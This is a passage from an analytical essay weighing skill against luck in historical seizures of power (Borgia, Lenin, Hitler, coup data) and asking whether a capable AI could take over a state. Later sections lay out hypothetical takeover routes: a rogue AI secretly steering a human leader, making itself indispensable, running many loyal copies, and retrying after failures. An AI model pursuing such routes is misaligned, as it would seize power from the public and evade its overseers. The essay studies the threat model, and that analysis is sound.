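Cesare had managed the first three by the time his father, Alexander, died in August 1503, but he was dangerously ill himself. He later told Machiavelli that he had thought of everything that might happen when his father died, except that he might be dying too.

In the terms used here, Cesare's father and the French troops were circumstance, and his own illness was luck. His father's death was hardly luck, since Alexander was 72 and Cesare had planned for it. Machiavelli blamed Cesare's fall on the extreme malice of fortune, but he also said Cesare made one mistake, letting a cardinal he had wronged become Pope Julius II. Julius soon arrested him and took his lands.

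The upper-tail reply leaves out cases like this one, where an observer chose someone for his ability and he failed anyway. But this is only one case, and we mostly have Machiavelli's word for Cesare's ability. Cesare also started with much more help than most people who try to take a state.

### Half of our actions

Later in *The Prince*, Machiavelli says that fortune decides half of what we do and leaves us "the other half, or perhaps a little less". According to a footnote in the English edition, Frederick the Great of Prussia attributed three-quarters to chance. Neither man based his figure on data. In the model from the last section, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If skill accounted for half of the variation in that model, a newcomer as skilled as the average winner would succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

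Machiavelli thinks skill works mostly through preparation. He compares fortune to a river that floods the plain. Nobody can stop the flood, but people can build embankments in fine weather. He blames the extent of the damage from the foreign invasions of his time on the Italians' failure to prepare.

Machiavelli claims that the same conduct succeeds in one period and fails in another. His example is Pope Julius II, who did everything impetuously. When Julius marched on Bologna, the Venetians and the king of Spain hesitated, and the king of France felt obliged to help. Machiavelli argues that a pope who had waited for everyone's agreement would never have marched. He thinks Julius always succeeded because his times suited impetuous men and he died before they changed. If Julius had lived until caution was needed, Machiavelli says, he would have been ruined, because he couldn't have acted any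 other way.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn what skill is by studying winners. Julius's boldness wouldn't count as skill in the sense used here, because it only helped in the situations he happened to meet. The ability to change one's conduct with the times would count, but Machiavelli thought very few people have it, partly because a man who has always prospered by acting in one way can't be persuaded to stop.

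### Eventful and event-making men

In *The Hero in History* (1943), the American philosopher Sidney Hook distinguished two kinds of people who change the course of history. "Eventful" people do so because of the position they happen to occupy, while "event-making" people do so through unusual intelligence, will or character.

The Spectator's *Analysis of the Hero* (1945), a review of Sidney Hook's book, gives his examples. Constantine was eventful, because his conversion to Christianity mattered enormously as a result of his being Roman emperor. Lenin was event-making, because he overcame his comrades' opposition to the October Revolution, which wouldn't have happened without him. Columbus was neither, because although he had heroic qualities, someone else would soon have reached America.

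Judging how far skill decided each case means asking what would have happened if someone else had been in the usurper's place. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, argued that if Napoleon had never lived, another man would have filled his place, because the man has always been found as soon as he became necessary. Hook asked how Engels could know this, since a society may urgently need a great man and not get one.

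Engels's argument has the same flaw as the argument from famous usurpers. We tend to say that a country "needed" a strongman when one turned up, and historians have little reason to list the crises in which nobody did. *The Philosophy of History and Necessity* (A.A.B., 1943), a furious Marxist reply to Hook, doesn't fix this. It argues that economic stages necessarily succeed one another, so feudalism would have followed the Roman Empire with or without the barbarian invasions. Even if that is true, we couldn't infer from it who would have ruled any particular kingdom, or whether a given plot would have worked.

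Engels had a better case on Napoleon himself than Hook allowed. Emmanuel Sieyès, the politician behind the coup of November 1799, wanted a general to supply the soldiers and first chose Barthélemy Joubert, who died in battle in Italy that August. Bonaparte returned from Egypt in October. Even without Bonaparte, a general would probably have helped overthrow the French government around then, though Joubert might not have gone on to make himself emperor or invade Russia.

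### What the data on coups show

Researchers have counted coups more thoroughly than any other kind of seizure of power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The dataset they published in 2011 contains 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, or just under half. The share has stayed close to half as they have added new cases.

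This is far above the one in a thousand assumed in the last section, mostly because Powell and Thyne count a much narrower group than everyone who ever wanted to rule. Their plotters are already inside the state and have acted openly, so the data leave out plots that the police broke up or the plotters abandoned. If only one plot in ten gets that far (an invented figure), a success rate of one in two for attempts would mean one in twenty for plots. Plotters also choose their moment, so many of the attempts took place when the government was already weak.

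The data still count against the idea that a state is nearly impossible to seize. More than 200 groups did it in six decades, most of them led by officers few people outside their own countries could name today. But this gives only limited support to the argument from famous usurpers. If ordinary colonels regularly take over states, then doing so is poor evidence of genius, and a highly capable AI's advantage over an ordinary colonel matters less than whether it has troops, as the colonel does.

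In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh divided coup attempts by whether the plotters came from the top, middle or bottom of the armed forces. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts from the top succeeded, compared with about two-fifths from the middle and under a third from the bottom.

Singh explains this by treating a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A plotter succeeds by convincing everybody that he has already won. Generals can do this quietly by calling other commanders to a meeting and presenting the coup as settled. Colonels can't summon generals, so coups by middle-ranking officers often involve seizing a radio station and announcing that the government has fallen. Sergeants lack the authority and usually have little idea who else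 would join them.

So a plotter's rank, which he holds before the attempt begins, can more than double his chances. Some of this gap could still be due to skill, since armies promote people partly for ability, and generals may therefore be better plotters than sergeants. But armies also promote people for loyalty, and governments that fear coups do this deliberately, which should make generals worse or at least less eager plotters. Singh's mechanism also works without generals being cleverer, because a general can call a meeting whatever his ability.

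Rank didn't decide the outcome of coups either, since about a third of those from the top failed and more than a quarter of those from the bottom succeeded. Jerry Rawlings, a junior air force officer in Ghana, led a failed mutiny in May 1979. His speech at his trial made him popular, and in June other soldiers freed him from prison and put him in charge of the country. He handed over to an elected government that September, then overthrew it on 31 December 1981. He is one of the few people anywhere to have taken power in more than one coup, which suggests that personal appeal can make up for low rank. But his later victories weren't independent of the failed mutiny, which had made him famous.

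Position probably matters at least as much for seizures of power that involve AI. Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage a coup with the help of AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, who already hold powerful positions. It also suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. In that case, both the number of attempts and their success rate would depend on circumstance.

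### Leaders who died by chance

If impersonal forces decided everything, replacing one ruler with another would make little difference. This is hard to test, because countries usually change leaders for a reason, such as a recession or a lost war, and that reason may itself change the country's course. To avoid this problem, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth then changes by more than usual, the change of leader is the likely cause.

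They found 57 such leaders since the Second World War, and growth did change. *The importance of the individual in history* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2020), an essay which argues that individuals matter, puts the effect at 1.5 percentage points a year. That is a lot, since an economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5 per cent growth and in about 35 years at 2 per cent. The effect was stronger in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

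In a second paper, Jones and Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 succeeded, and compared the successes with the failures. Countries whose autocrat was killed were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than countries whose autocrat survived. Conditions in a country may affect whether an assassin tries at all, but whether he hits his target is largely chance. Jones and Olken write, as quoted in Engelsberg Ideas, that "the path of a bullet" can change a country's history. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, a few minutes before a bomb exploded there.

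These results are good evidence against the extreme form of the trends-and-forces theory, at least for rulers who already hold power. They are much weaker evidence about skill, because Jones and Olken show that leaders differ in their effects, and a leader can have a large effect by being incompetent. Their study also covers what people do with power rather than how they get it. Still, for usurpers too, chance helps decide which individuals end up in power, and it matters a good deal which ones do.

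### Lenin

Lenin is the strongest case for individual skill, because even people whose theories implied otherwise have conceded that he was necessary. Leon Trotsky, who organised the October rising, was a Marxist and should have thought that economic forces were decisive. Yet his *History of the Russian Revolution* grants that without Lenin the party might have missed its chance for many years, which a writer in The New York Review of Books calls an "un-Marxist admission". In a 1935 diary he wrote more bluntly that the revolution would still have happened if he had been absent from the capital, provided Lenin was there, but not if both had been absent. He tried to reconcile this with Marxism by adding that Lenin was himself a product of Russian history.

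Hook used the two Russian revolutions of 1917 as a test case. He thought the February revolution, which overthrew the tsar, was inevitable, and the October revolution depended on Lenin. Another writer in The New York Review of Books agreed about October and concluded that a revolution that depended on one man was "fortuitous", which undermines Leninism as a doctrine.

Lenin owed much of his rise to circumstance. The war had wrecked the Russian army and economy, and he played no part in the tsar's fall. He was living in Switzerland, and in January 1917 he had told an audience of young socialists that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. After the tsar fell, the German government let him cross Germany by train because it wanted Russia out of the war. The new Provisional Government kept fighting, which made it unpopular. It also allowed so much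 political freedom that the writer and activist Tariq Ali calls the months from February to October the freest in Russian history.

Lenin was also lucky. In December 1907, he barely made it across breaking ice in the Gulf of Bothnia while fleeing with guides who had been drinking. By August 1917 he was in hiding and several other leaders of his party, the Bolsheviks, were in prison. Then the army's commander, General Kornilov, moved troops towards the capital, which Lenin had neither caused nor foreseen. The government needed the Bolsheviks to help defend the city, and the party came out armed and popular.

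Lenin's own contribution was to persuade his party. When he returned in April 1917, most of its leaders were ready to compromise with the other socialist parties and the new government, and he talked them out of it. In October he got the Central Committee to vote for an armed rising, by ten votes to two. Szamuely (1970) writes in *The greatest revolutionary* that he "literally forced them to seize power".

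Alexander Rabinowitch's history *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976) gives a less heroic account. In mid-September Lenin sent letters from hiding that demanded an immediate rising, but the Central Committee ignored the demand and voted to keep only one copy of the letters. Its members in the capital saw that workers and soldiers would fight to defend the soviets, the elected councils that many of them trusted, but might not fight for the Bolsheviks alone. So they waited until the government moved against them in October, on the eve of a national congress of soviets, and presented the takeover as self-defence. Rabinowitch credits the party's success largely to its openness and its feel for the popular mood. If he is right, Lenin's determination was necessary, but his followers also had to disobey him about the timing.

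Even if Trotsky and Hook are right that the October Revolution would not have happened without Lenin, he was not necessarily likely to succeed. He might have raised the Bolsheviks' chances only from nearly zero to one in five.

Lenin's influence over the committee also came partly from his position in the party. He had led the Bolsheviks since they formed in 1903 and had chosen many of the people he was arguing with, so a new recruit who made the same speeches would hardly have got the same vote.

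### Hitler

Hitler's party contested national elections under the same leader in very different conditions, which is close to an experiment. In 1928, when the economy was doing fairly well, the Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote. After the Depression began, they won 18 per cent in 1930 and 37 per cent in July 1932. Hitler's oratory can't have improved enough to explain a fourteenfold rise. The party's organisation had improved a good deal, and he deserves some of the credit for that, but the main change was that around six million Germans were registered as unemployed.

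The Depression doesn't explain why the Nazis gained more from it than other enemies of the republic did. The Communists gained too, but much less, and the main conservative nationalist party lost ground. This difference is the best evidence that Hitler had unusual political ability. He had a rare talent for speaking to crowds, and he had kept control of a quarrelsome movement since 1921, when he threatened to resign unless its members gave him dictatorial powers.

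Hitler's rise to power also depended on luck. When police fired on his marchers in Munich in 1923, a bullet killed the man whose arm was linked with his.

Henry Ashby Turner, in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), argues that Hitler's career was in serious trouble by the end of 1932. In August President Hindenburg had refused to make him chancellor, and Hitler had turned down a lesser post. In November the Nazi vote had fallen to 33 per cent. The party was short of money, and one of its most important leaders had resigned. A private feud saved Hitler. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, wanted revenge on Kurt von Schleicher, who had replaced him, so he negotiated with Hitler and helped persuade Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. Papen expected the conservatives in the cabinet, which included only two other Nazis, to control Hitler. Turner thinks that if a few men had made slightly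 different decisions, Germany would more likely have had a military government.

Ian Kershaw, author of the Hitler biography *Hubris* (1998), agrees that the miscalculations of people close to Hindenburg did more to make Hitler chancellor than anything Hitler did himself. He differs from Turner mainly over the causes of those miscalculations. Turner stresses how easily those few men could have chosen differently, while Kershaw gives more weight to the damage that war, defeat and economic crisis had done to society, and to elites who wanted to be rid of democracy. Kershaw treats Hitler's power largely as a social product, created by what Hitler's followers and allies expected of him.

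On either account, Hitler's skill wasn't the main cause of his appointment as chancellor. Scott Alexander's argument that a superintelligence would at least match Hitler rests on Hitler's oratory and his understanding of people's prejudices. Those skills explain the election results of 1930 and 1932 quite well, but not the appointment in January 1933, which a handful of men decided in private, mostly for reasons of their own.

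Hitler's refusal of the vice-chancellorship shows how easily the outcome affects our judgement of skill. In December 1932 it looked like a blunder that might destroy his party. By February 1933, when he was chancellor, the same decision, made on the same information, looked like steady nerve.

Hitler's own actions mattered far more once he was in office. When the parliament building burned down on 27 February, he had a decree suspending civil liberties by the next day. Within a month parliament had given him the power to make laws without it, and by July the Nazis were the only legal party. He acted ruthlessly and quickly, but he was already an insider, with police forces under his allies' command. In Singh's terms, he had moved from the bottom to the top before his decisive attempt.

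### Measuring skill before the result is known

Nearly all the judgements of skill above come from people who knew the outcome. Politics also affects these judgements. Engelsberg Ideas suggests that people tend to call an event inevitable when it fits their political beliefs and accidental when it doesn't, and gives the Russian Revolution as an example. We would want a measure of each plotter's ability that doesn't depend on whether his plot succeeded.

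A long record can separate skill from luck in a way that a single coup can't. Generals come closest to having one, because some of them fought dozens of battles. A general with no special ability who fought 20 evenly matched battles would win 16 or more about 0.6 per cent of the time. Among a thousand such generals, luck alone would produce about six records that good, so a much larger number would show that some generals really were better than others.

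In a 2017 blog post, the analyst Ethan Arsht rated generals using a method from baseball, which compares a player's results with what an ordinary replacement would have achieved. Using several thousand battles from Wikipedia, his model estimated how likely an average general was to win each battle with the same troops, then raised the actual general's score for doing better and lowered it for doing worse. Napoleon came first, well ahead of Julius Caesar.

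The ranking adjusts for the number of soldiers but not their training, so Napoleon gets some of the credit for the French army. Credit also adds up over a career, which favours generals who won early and kept their commands. A gifted commander who died in his second battle would rank low, as Joubert might have. The method therefore reduces survivorship bias but doesn't remove it, and it does show that Napoleon's reputation rests on more than one lucky battle.

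Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for plotters. A study could rank the leaders of several hundred coups and revolutions, including failed ones, by what they had achieved before their attempts, such as promotions, election results and success in earlier conspiracies. It would adjust for each leader's rank and the state of the country, then test how well the ranking predicted success. The adjustment would be difficult, as Hitler's elections show, and the data would be incomplete for anyone who failed early. But we would learn more about P(success | skill) from even a rough version than from another biography of Lenin.

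Napoleon also shows why a measure of one skill might not be enough. Arsht ranks him as the greatest general in history, but the coup he led in 1799 nearly failed because he was bad at talking to politicians. On the second day, he walked into the lower house of parliament to address the deputies, who shouted him down and jostled him until soldiers had to pull him out. His brother Lucien, who was presiding over the house, went outside and told the troops that deputies with daggers were terrorising the majority. The troops then cleared the hall.

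## Whether an AI's abilities are the kind that win power

Napoleon was exceptional at planning military campaigns, but he needed his brother's help to deal with a room of hostile deputies. An AI could likewise excel at engineering but lack the abilities that win power. Defenders of the upper-tail reply can stipulate that the AI they fear would also excel at strategy and persuasion, but this leaves open whether anyone will build such a system and whether the usurpers won by those abilities.

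### Stalin and the physicists

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, doubts that intelligence and the ability to win power go together. Asked what intelligence is, he had answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind, and Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel concedes that he had basically defined intelligence as power.

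If we instead define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, and he observes that physicists aren't running the world. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he has the authority of the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples because their designers built them to reward little besides strategic reasoning.

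AI companies currently make their systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel thinks skill at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. He grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, so he doesn't rule out an AI winning power. But he thinks we can't infer political ability from brilliance in science.

Besides his two definitions, we could use a third that compares what two people would achieve from the same starting position, across many such positions. From 1922 Stalin was the party's general secretary and could choose officials all over the country, so his achievements were partly due to his office. Comparing people from equal starts removes that advantage, and it is close to what defenders of the upper-tail reply mean by skill. But abstract reasoning might still contribute little to success from an equal start, so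 this definition doesn't answer the factual question.

The physicists are weaker evidence than they look, because there are only about 200 national leaders at any time. If one adult in 5,000 is a physicist (a guess), we should expect fewer than one physicist among them, even if physicists were ten times as likely as other people to become national leaders. Yet Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, has a physics degree, and Angela Merkel, who governed Germany for 16 years, trained as a physicist. Both won elections, however, rather than seizing power.

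### What his readers replied

Several readers answered that intelligence can matter a great deal even if other traits matter too. A person with an IQ of 70 is very unlikely to become president, but a politician also needs charisma, a desire for power and a tolerance for risk.

The simple model of skill and luck gives this reply some support. Suppose skill is abstract reasoning, luck is everything else, including charisma, and reasoning accounts for a quarter of the variation. The average winner is then only in about the top 5 per cent for reasoning, so rulers would be clever but not brilliant, which is roughly what Patel observes. But someone six standard deviations above average in reasoning would still win 46 per cent of the time, unless a plotter needs some minimum of trust and authority before his reasoning can help him.

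Other readers used one of Patel's examples against him. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ only modestly predicts income, while a nation's average IQ strongly predicts how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, went on to build an empire. The readers pointed out that a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and pass memories between the copies.

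This is a good reply to anyone who pictures a single isolated genius. Copies with the same goals would also avoid the risk that a new member might inform on the rest, which ruins many human conspiracies. But Britain's inventors knew different things, and the country had the ships, banks and courts to use what they knew. A thousand copies of one system would have similar blind spots and would lack those resources.

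Patel also expects AI to gain power, but he thinks this will happen through automated firms outcompeting everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than through one AI outthinking everyone. If he is right, humans could still lose control, but the East India Company would be a better precedent than Lenin.

The longest published reply came from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that reposted the essay. The reader argues that a great physicist may be an idiot about social matters, while Trump has authority but little sense of what physics and technology would let him do with it. According to the reader, nobody combines the two, but an AI trained on the right data could "in principle" have a physicist's understanding and Trump's social intuition, in thousands of cooperating copies. Such a system would be frightening, but the argument doesn't rebut Patel's main point,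 because he was asking whether present training provides the right data.

### Tested ability and political office

Biographers of usurpers judge ability after they know who won, but for elected politicians researchers have a measure taken beforehand. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records of the more than 200,000 candidates for Sweden's parliament and municipal councils between 1982 and 2010. It links the records of men born between 1951 and 1980 to the tests that the Swedish military gave to about 90 per cent of each year's young men, usually at 18.

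The written test covered problem-solving and verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning. A psychologist also interviewed men who scored 5 or more out of 9 and rated their leadership potential on traits such as perseverance, initiative and tolerance of stress. The average man scored just over 5 on both measures.

Scores rose with the importance of the office. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test and 0.70 above on leadership. Members of parliament scored 0.84 above on the cognitive test, which puts the average member ahead of about 80 per cent of men. Privileged upbringing explains little of this, because elected politicians also outscored their own brothers. Their lead over their brothers was about 70 per cent as large as their lead over the general population on the cognitive test, and 78 per cent as large on leadership.

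The table compares politicians with some other occupations in 2011. The politicians' averages are slightly lower here than in the figures above, which pool six elections.

| Men born 1951–1980 | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
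| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Patel is right that the people in charge aren't the best abstract reasoners, at least in Sweden, where doctors and economists score well above them. But the economists score well below them on leadership. The two scores had a correlation of 0.34 among Swedish men, so a very high score on one predicts only a modest advantage on the other.

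One of his readers thought that ten more IQ points would have made Trump less effective, because pausing to think looks weak in a debate. That may be true of Trump, but in the Swedish data, scores are higher at each step up.

By a rough calculation, tested reasoning accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in whatever gets a person into Sweden's parliament. The parliament has 349 members, or about one for every 21,000 adults. In the model of skill and luck, people selected that strictly would average 4.1 standard deviations above the mean on whatever gets them in, but members average only 0.84 above the mean on the cognitive test. The share is much the same if we count only people who stood for some office, which removes those with no interest in politics. A man two standard deviations above average on the test would be about five times as likely as an average man to become a member,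 but his chance would still be about 1 in 6,000. At six standard deviations, higher than anyone in Sweden, it would be about 1 in 330.

These numbers count against the idea that raw intelligence leads straight to power. But the test was coarse, and the out-of-range objection applies to the far end of the calculation, which rests on a bell curve that nobody can check. Swedish parties also choose their candidates by ranking them on lists, so years of loyal committee work count for a lot, but plotters don't win through committee work. Reasoning may matter more in a conspiracy than in a party branch, or it may matter less and ruthlessness more, and we can't tell which from the Swedish records.

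### Persuasion

Among humans, then, reasoning and political ability are only loosely linked. In an AI, the link could be much stronger or absent, depending on its training, so we need to look at what actual systems can do.

Persuasion is the ability researchers have tested best. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments that Clark described in his newsletter. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters. It also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had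 already had about 10,000 such conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21p, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased it by about 7p.

These results count against Patel's view that present training builds other abilities. The persuaders were general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers only instructed them, for example, to supply plenty of information. Whatever made them good at coding didn't stop them from becoming more persuasive than world champion debaters. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

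But the AI won mostly by making factual claims, which is more like a scientist than a demagogue. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 in a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed. The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which claims were false.

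That would help a propagandist a great deal, but it would help a conspirator less, because the people he needs have more reason to check what they hear. A colonel who hears that three other regiments have joined the plot can call them. An AI that could talk privately to every officer at once, as some of Patel's readers imagined it doing with voters, would have a powerful tool for creating the expectation of victory that Singh thinks coups depend on. But talking to so many officers would also give them many chances to compare notes.

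The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The boost to donations was gone after about four and a half months. A usurper has to keep his followers for longer than that, though an AI could talk to the people it persuaded again.

The researchers cite earlier work which found that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive, so people may resist an AI's arguments less than we might expect. But the participants were paid volunteers discussing policy with a stranger, and the most any of them could lose was a pound. Agreeing with an AI about policy is very different from risking execution because it asked you to.

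### Forecasting politics

A plotter also has to judge when a government is weak and which of its supporters will desert it. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI systems with ten professional forecasters on subjects including elections, geopolitics and business. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI systems trailed the professionals by 20 points a question on the site's scoring rule. In spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions, too small to distinguish from chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the next round. In that round, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

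Then in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest for humans and machines, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the AI's developer, a man in Texas, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is a forecaster who a year earlier had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He has changed his mind, though he also works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

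Whether AI systems can match the best human forecasters is still in dispute. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the top systems level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares each new AI with forecasts that humans made in 2024. Both organisations have a stake in the answer, but the trend is clear enough that the objection probably affects when AI reaches parity more than whether it does.

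Good forecasts can make money, which a plotter could use. Hindustan Times mentions a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting firm, who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a betting market. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is an exceptional success, like Cortés's conquest. An AI from another firm, FutureSearch, gained 6 per cent on $100,000 in about three months, which is a respectable return but too little to fund an army.

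Plotters need a different kind of forecast from the ones in these contests. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and its questions concern events that the forecaster mostly can't influence. A plotter wants to know what will happen if he acts, such as whether the air force will stay in its hangars if the president is in custody by midnight. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about late 2025. A year later, experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but still thought AI was worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

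Access to information is another limit. The AI systems in these contests win by reading more news than anyone else can, but the reporters who covered Papen's meeting with Hitler in January 1933 didn't know what the two men had said. A system that could read officials' messages would be in a far better position, and it would have that access because somebody had let it in or failed to keep it out.

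More copies may not help much here. In spring 2026, the best single AI system trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, and teams of two to ten systems trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse, partly because the added systems were weaker. Thousands of copies could read more documents and watch more people, but they would not provide thousands of independent opinions.

### Games of alliance and betrayal

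In Diplomacy, the board game that Patel thinks has misled us, seven players control the powers of pre-war Europe. They bargain in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), many people long considered the game too hard for AI because success depends on social coordination as much as on tactics. In 2022, Meta built two systems that played it well.

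Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk and must infer each other's intentions from the board. It sometimes played Germany, traditionally a land power, as a mainly naval one in the early game. In one game it moved early into an Austrian home territory, which human players would often take as an act of war. People fear this sort of originality from a machine strategist.

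Cicero played full Diplomacy, including the conversation, in 40 games of an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) covers two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and concludes that Cicero won through strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Winning at Diplomacy therefore doesn't prove skill at negotiating.

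Newer language models can play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any of them play the full game. The software prompts each model to keep a private diary, rate its rivals on a scale from enemy to ally, and note which of its promises it means to keep. In one case study, the model playing France uses threats to negotiate with a smaller model playing Italy. France's units could already attack Italian territory by then, so the threats relied as much on France's position on the board as on the model's eloquence.

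Language models may also be better than most rulers at adapting their conduct to the times, which Machiavelli thought very few people could do. According to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), earlier research found that changing a model's instructions was enough to switch it from cooperative to adversarial bargaining, without retraining. If that carries over to higher stakes, an AI could act as impetuously as Julius II one year and conciliate patiently the next.

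However, Diplomacy leaves out the usurper's main difficulty, which is getting people to follow him. Each player starts with armies, everyone accepts his right to command them, and the pieces always obey. Lenin had to persuade his own committee to act, and Bonaparte's soldiers hesitated outside the hall until Lucien spoke to them. Someone unbeatable at Diplomacy would know whom to betray and when, but that skill alone would not give him command of any soldiers.

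### Borrowing a human leader

An AI that set out to take a state would start without an office, a legal right to command anyone, or a body. Lacking an office is a serious disadvantage, because rank alone can more than double a coup's chances. A general who invites other commanders to join him will be executed if the plot fails, and they know it, so his own risk is a kind of guarantee. Without a body, an AI would find it hard to give such a guarantee. It also couldn't credibly promise anyone a ministry, because it would have no government in which to appoint them.

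However, a rogue AI that people already consulted would start with a larger audience than any agitator has had. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. An audience wouldn't give the AI a chain of command, but Hitler also had only an audience for most of his career.

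An AI could make up for its lack of office and public standing by working through a human leader. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts this approach. A president or defence minister would already hold office, and he could appear on television, sign orders and make promises that officers would believe. He might not even know that the AI advising him had plans of its own.

People may stop obeying an official who breaks the rules that gave him his office. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. The members voted the decree down within hours, and he lost his office four months later. A cleverer adviser would probably have told him not to try, but it is hard to think of advice that would have made the attempt work.

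Leaders are also difficult to control from behind. Sieyès planned the coup that brought Bonaparte to power, but within weeks Bonaparte was First Consul and Sieyès had left the government for a seat in the Senate. Papen also failed to control Hitler. Japan's shoguns governed in the name of emperors for most of seven centuries, but they had the armies.

An AI might keep more influence over a leader it helped to power than Sieyès kept over Napoleon. It could draft the leader's orders, read his officials' reports for him and have access to his secrets, until he could hardly govern without it. He could still consult a rival system or have somebody switch the AI off, and he would have more reason to do so as his position became more secure.

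Working through a leader also changes which human cases are relevant. The attempt would be a human seizure of power with an exceptionally good adviser, rather than the work of a superhuman outsider. Its chances would depend heavily on the leader's rank, the loyalty of his troops and the state of the country, as they always have. That helps the AI if it finds a well-placed leader, since about half of all open coup attempts succeed even with ordinary advice. But much of the success would then come from the leader's position, while the upper-tail reply is about skill.

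## Whether an AI could wait, try again or outlast bad luck

An AI without the right human leader or crisis could wait in the hope that one would appear. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies heavily on this possibility to answer the objection that the famous usurpers were lucky. An AI, like Lenin, "can spend years failing until opportunity strikes too". It could also back several human leaders at once and put more effort into those who made progress.

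The author also says that smarter plotters need less luck. That is true in the simple model of skill and luck, but in the version where nobody can win without an opening, skill alone is never enough. Persistence might still help, because a plotter who keeps going has more chances to get an opening.

### Trying again

Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, whatever the results of earlier attempts. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent.

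This assumes that a failed usurper can always try again. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failure ends the campaign, for example because the plotter is dead or has no allies left. His chance of ever winning, W, is his chance of winning now plus his chance of failing, surviving and winning later:

W = p + (1−p)(1−d)W

Solving for W gives:

W = p / (p + (1−p)d)

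| Chance that each attempt succeeds (p) | One failure in ten ends the campaign (d = 0.1) | Half of failures end it (d = 0.5) | Any failure ends it (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 81% | 46% | 30% |

If each failure has a probability d of ending a plotter's attempts for good, persistence can multiply his chance of success by at most 1/d. Someone who survives nine failures in ten can improve his chance at most tenfold, however many years he has. That matters a great deal if he starts at 10 per cent, but if he starts at one in a thousand, his chance is still no better than one in a hundred.

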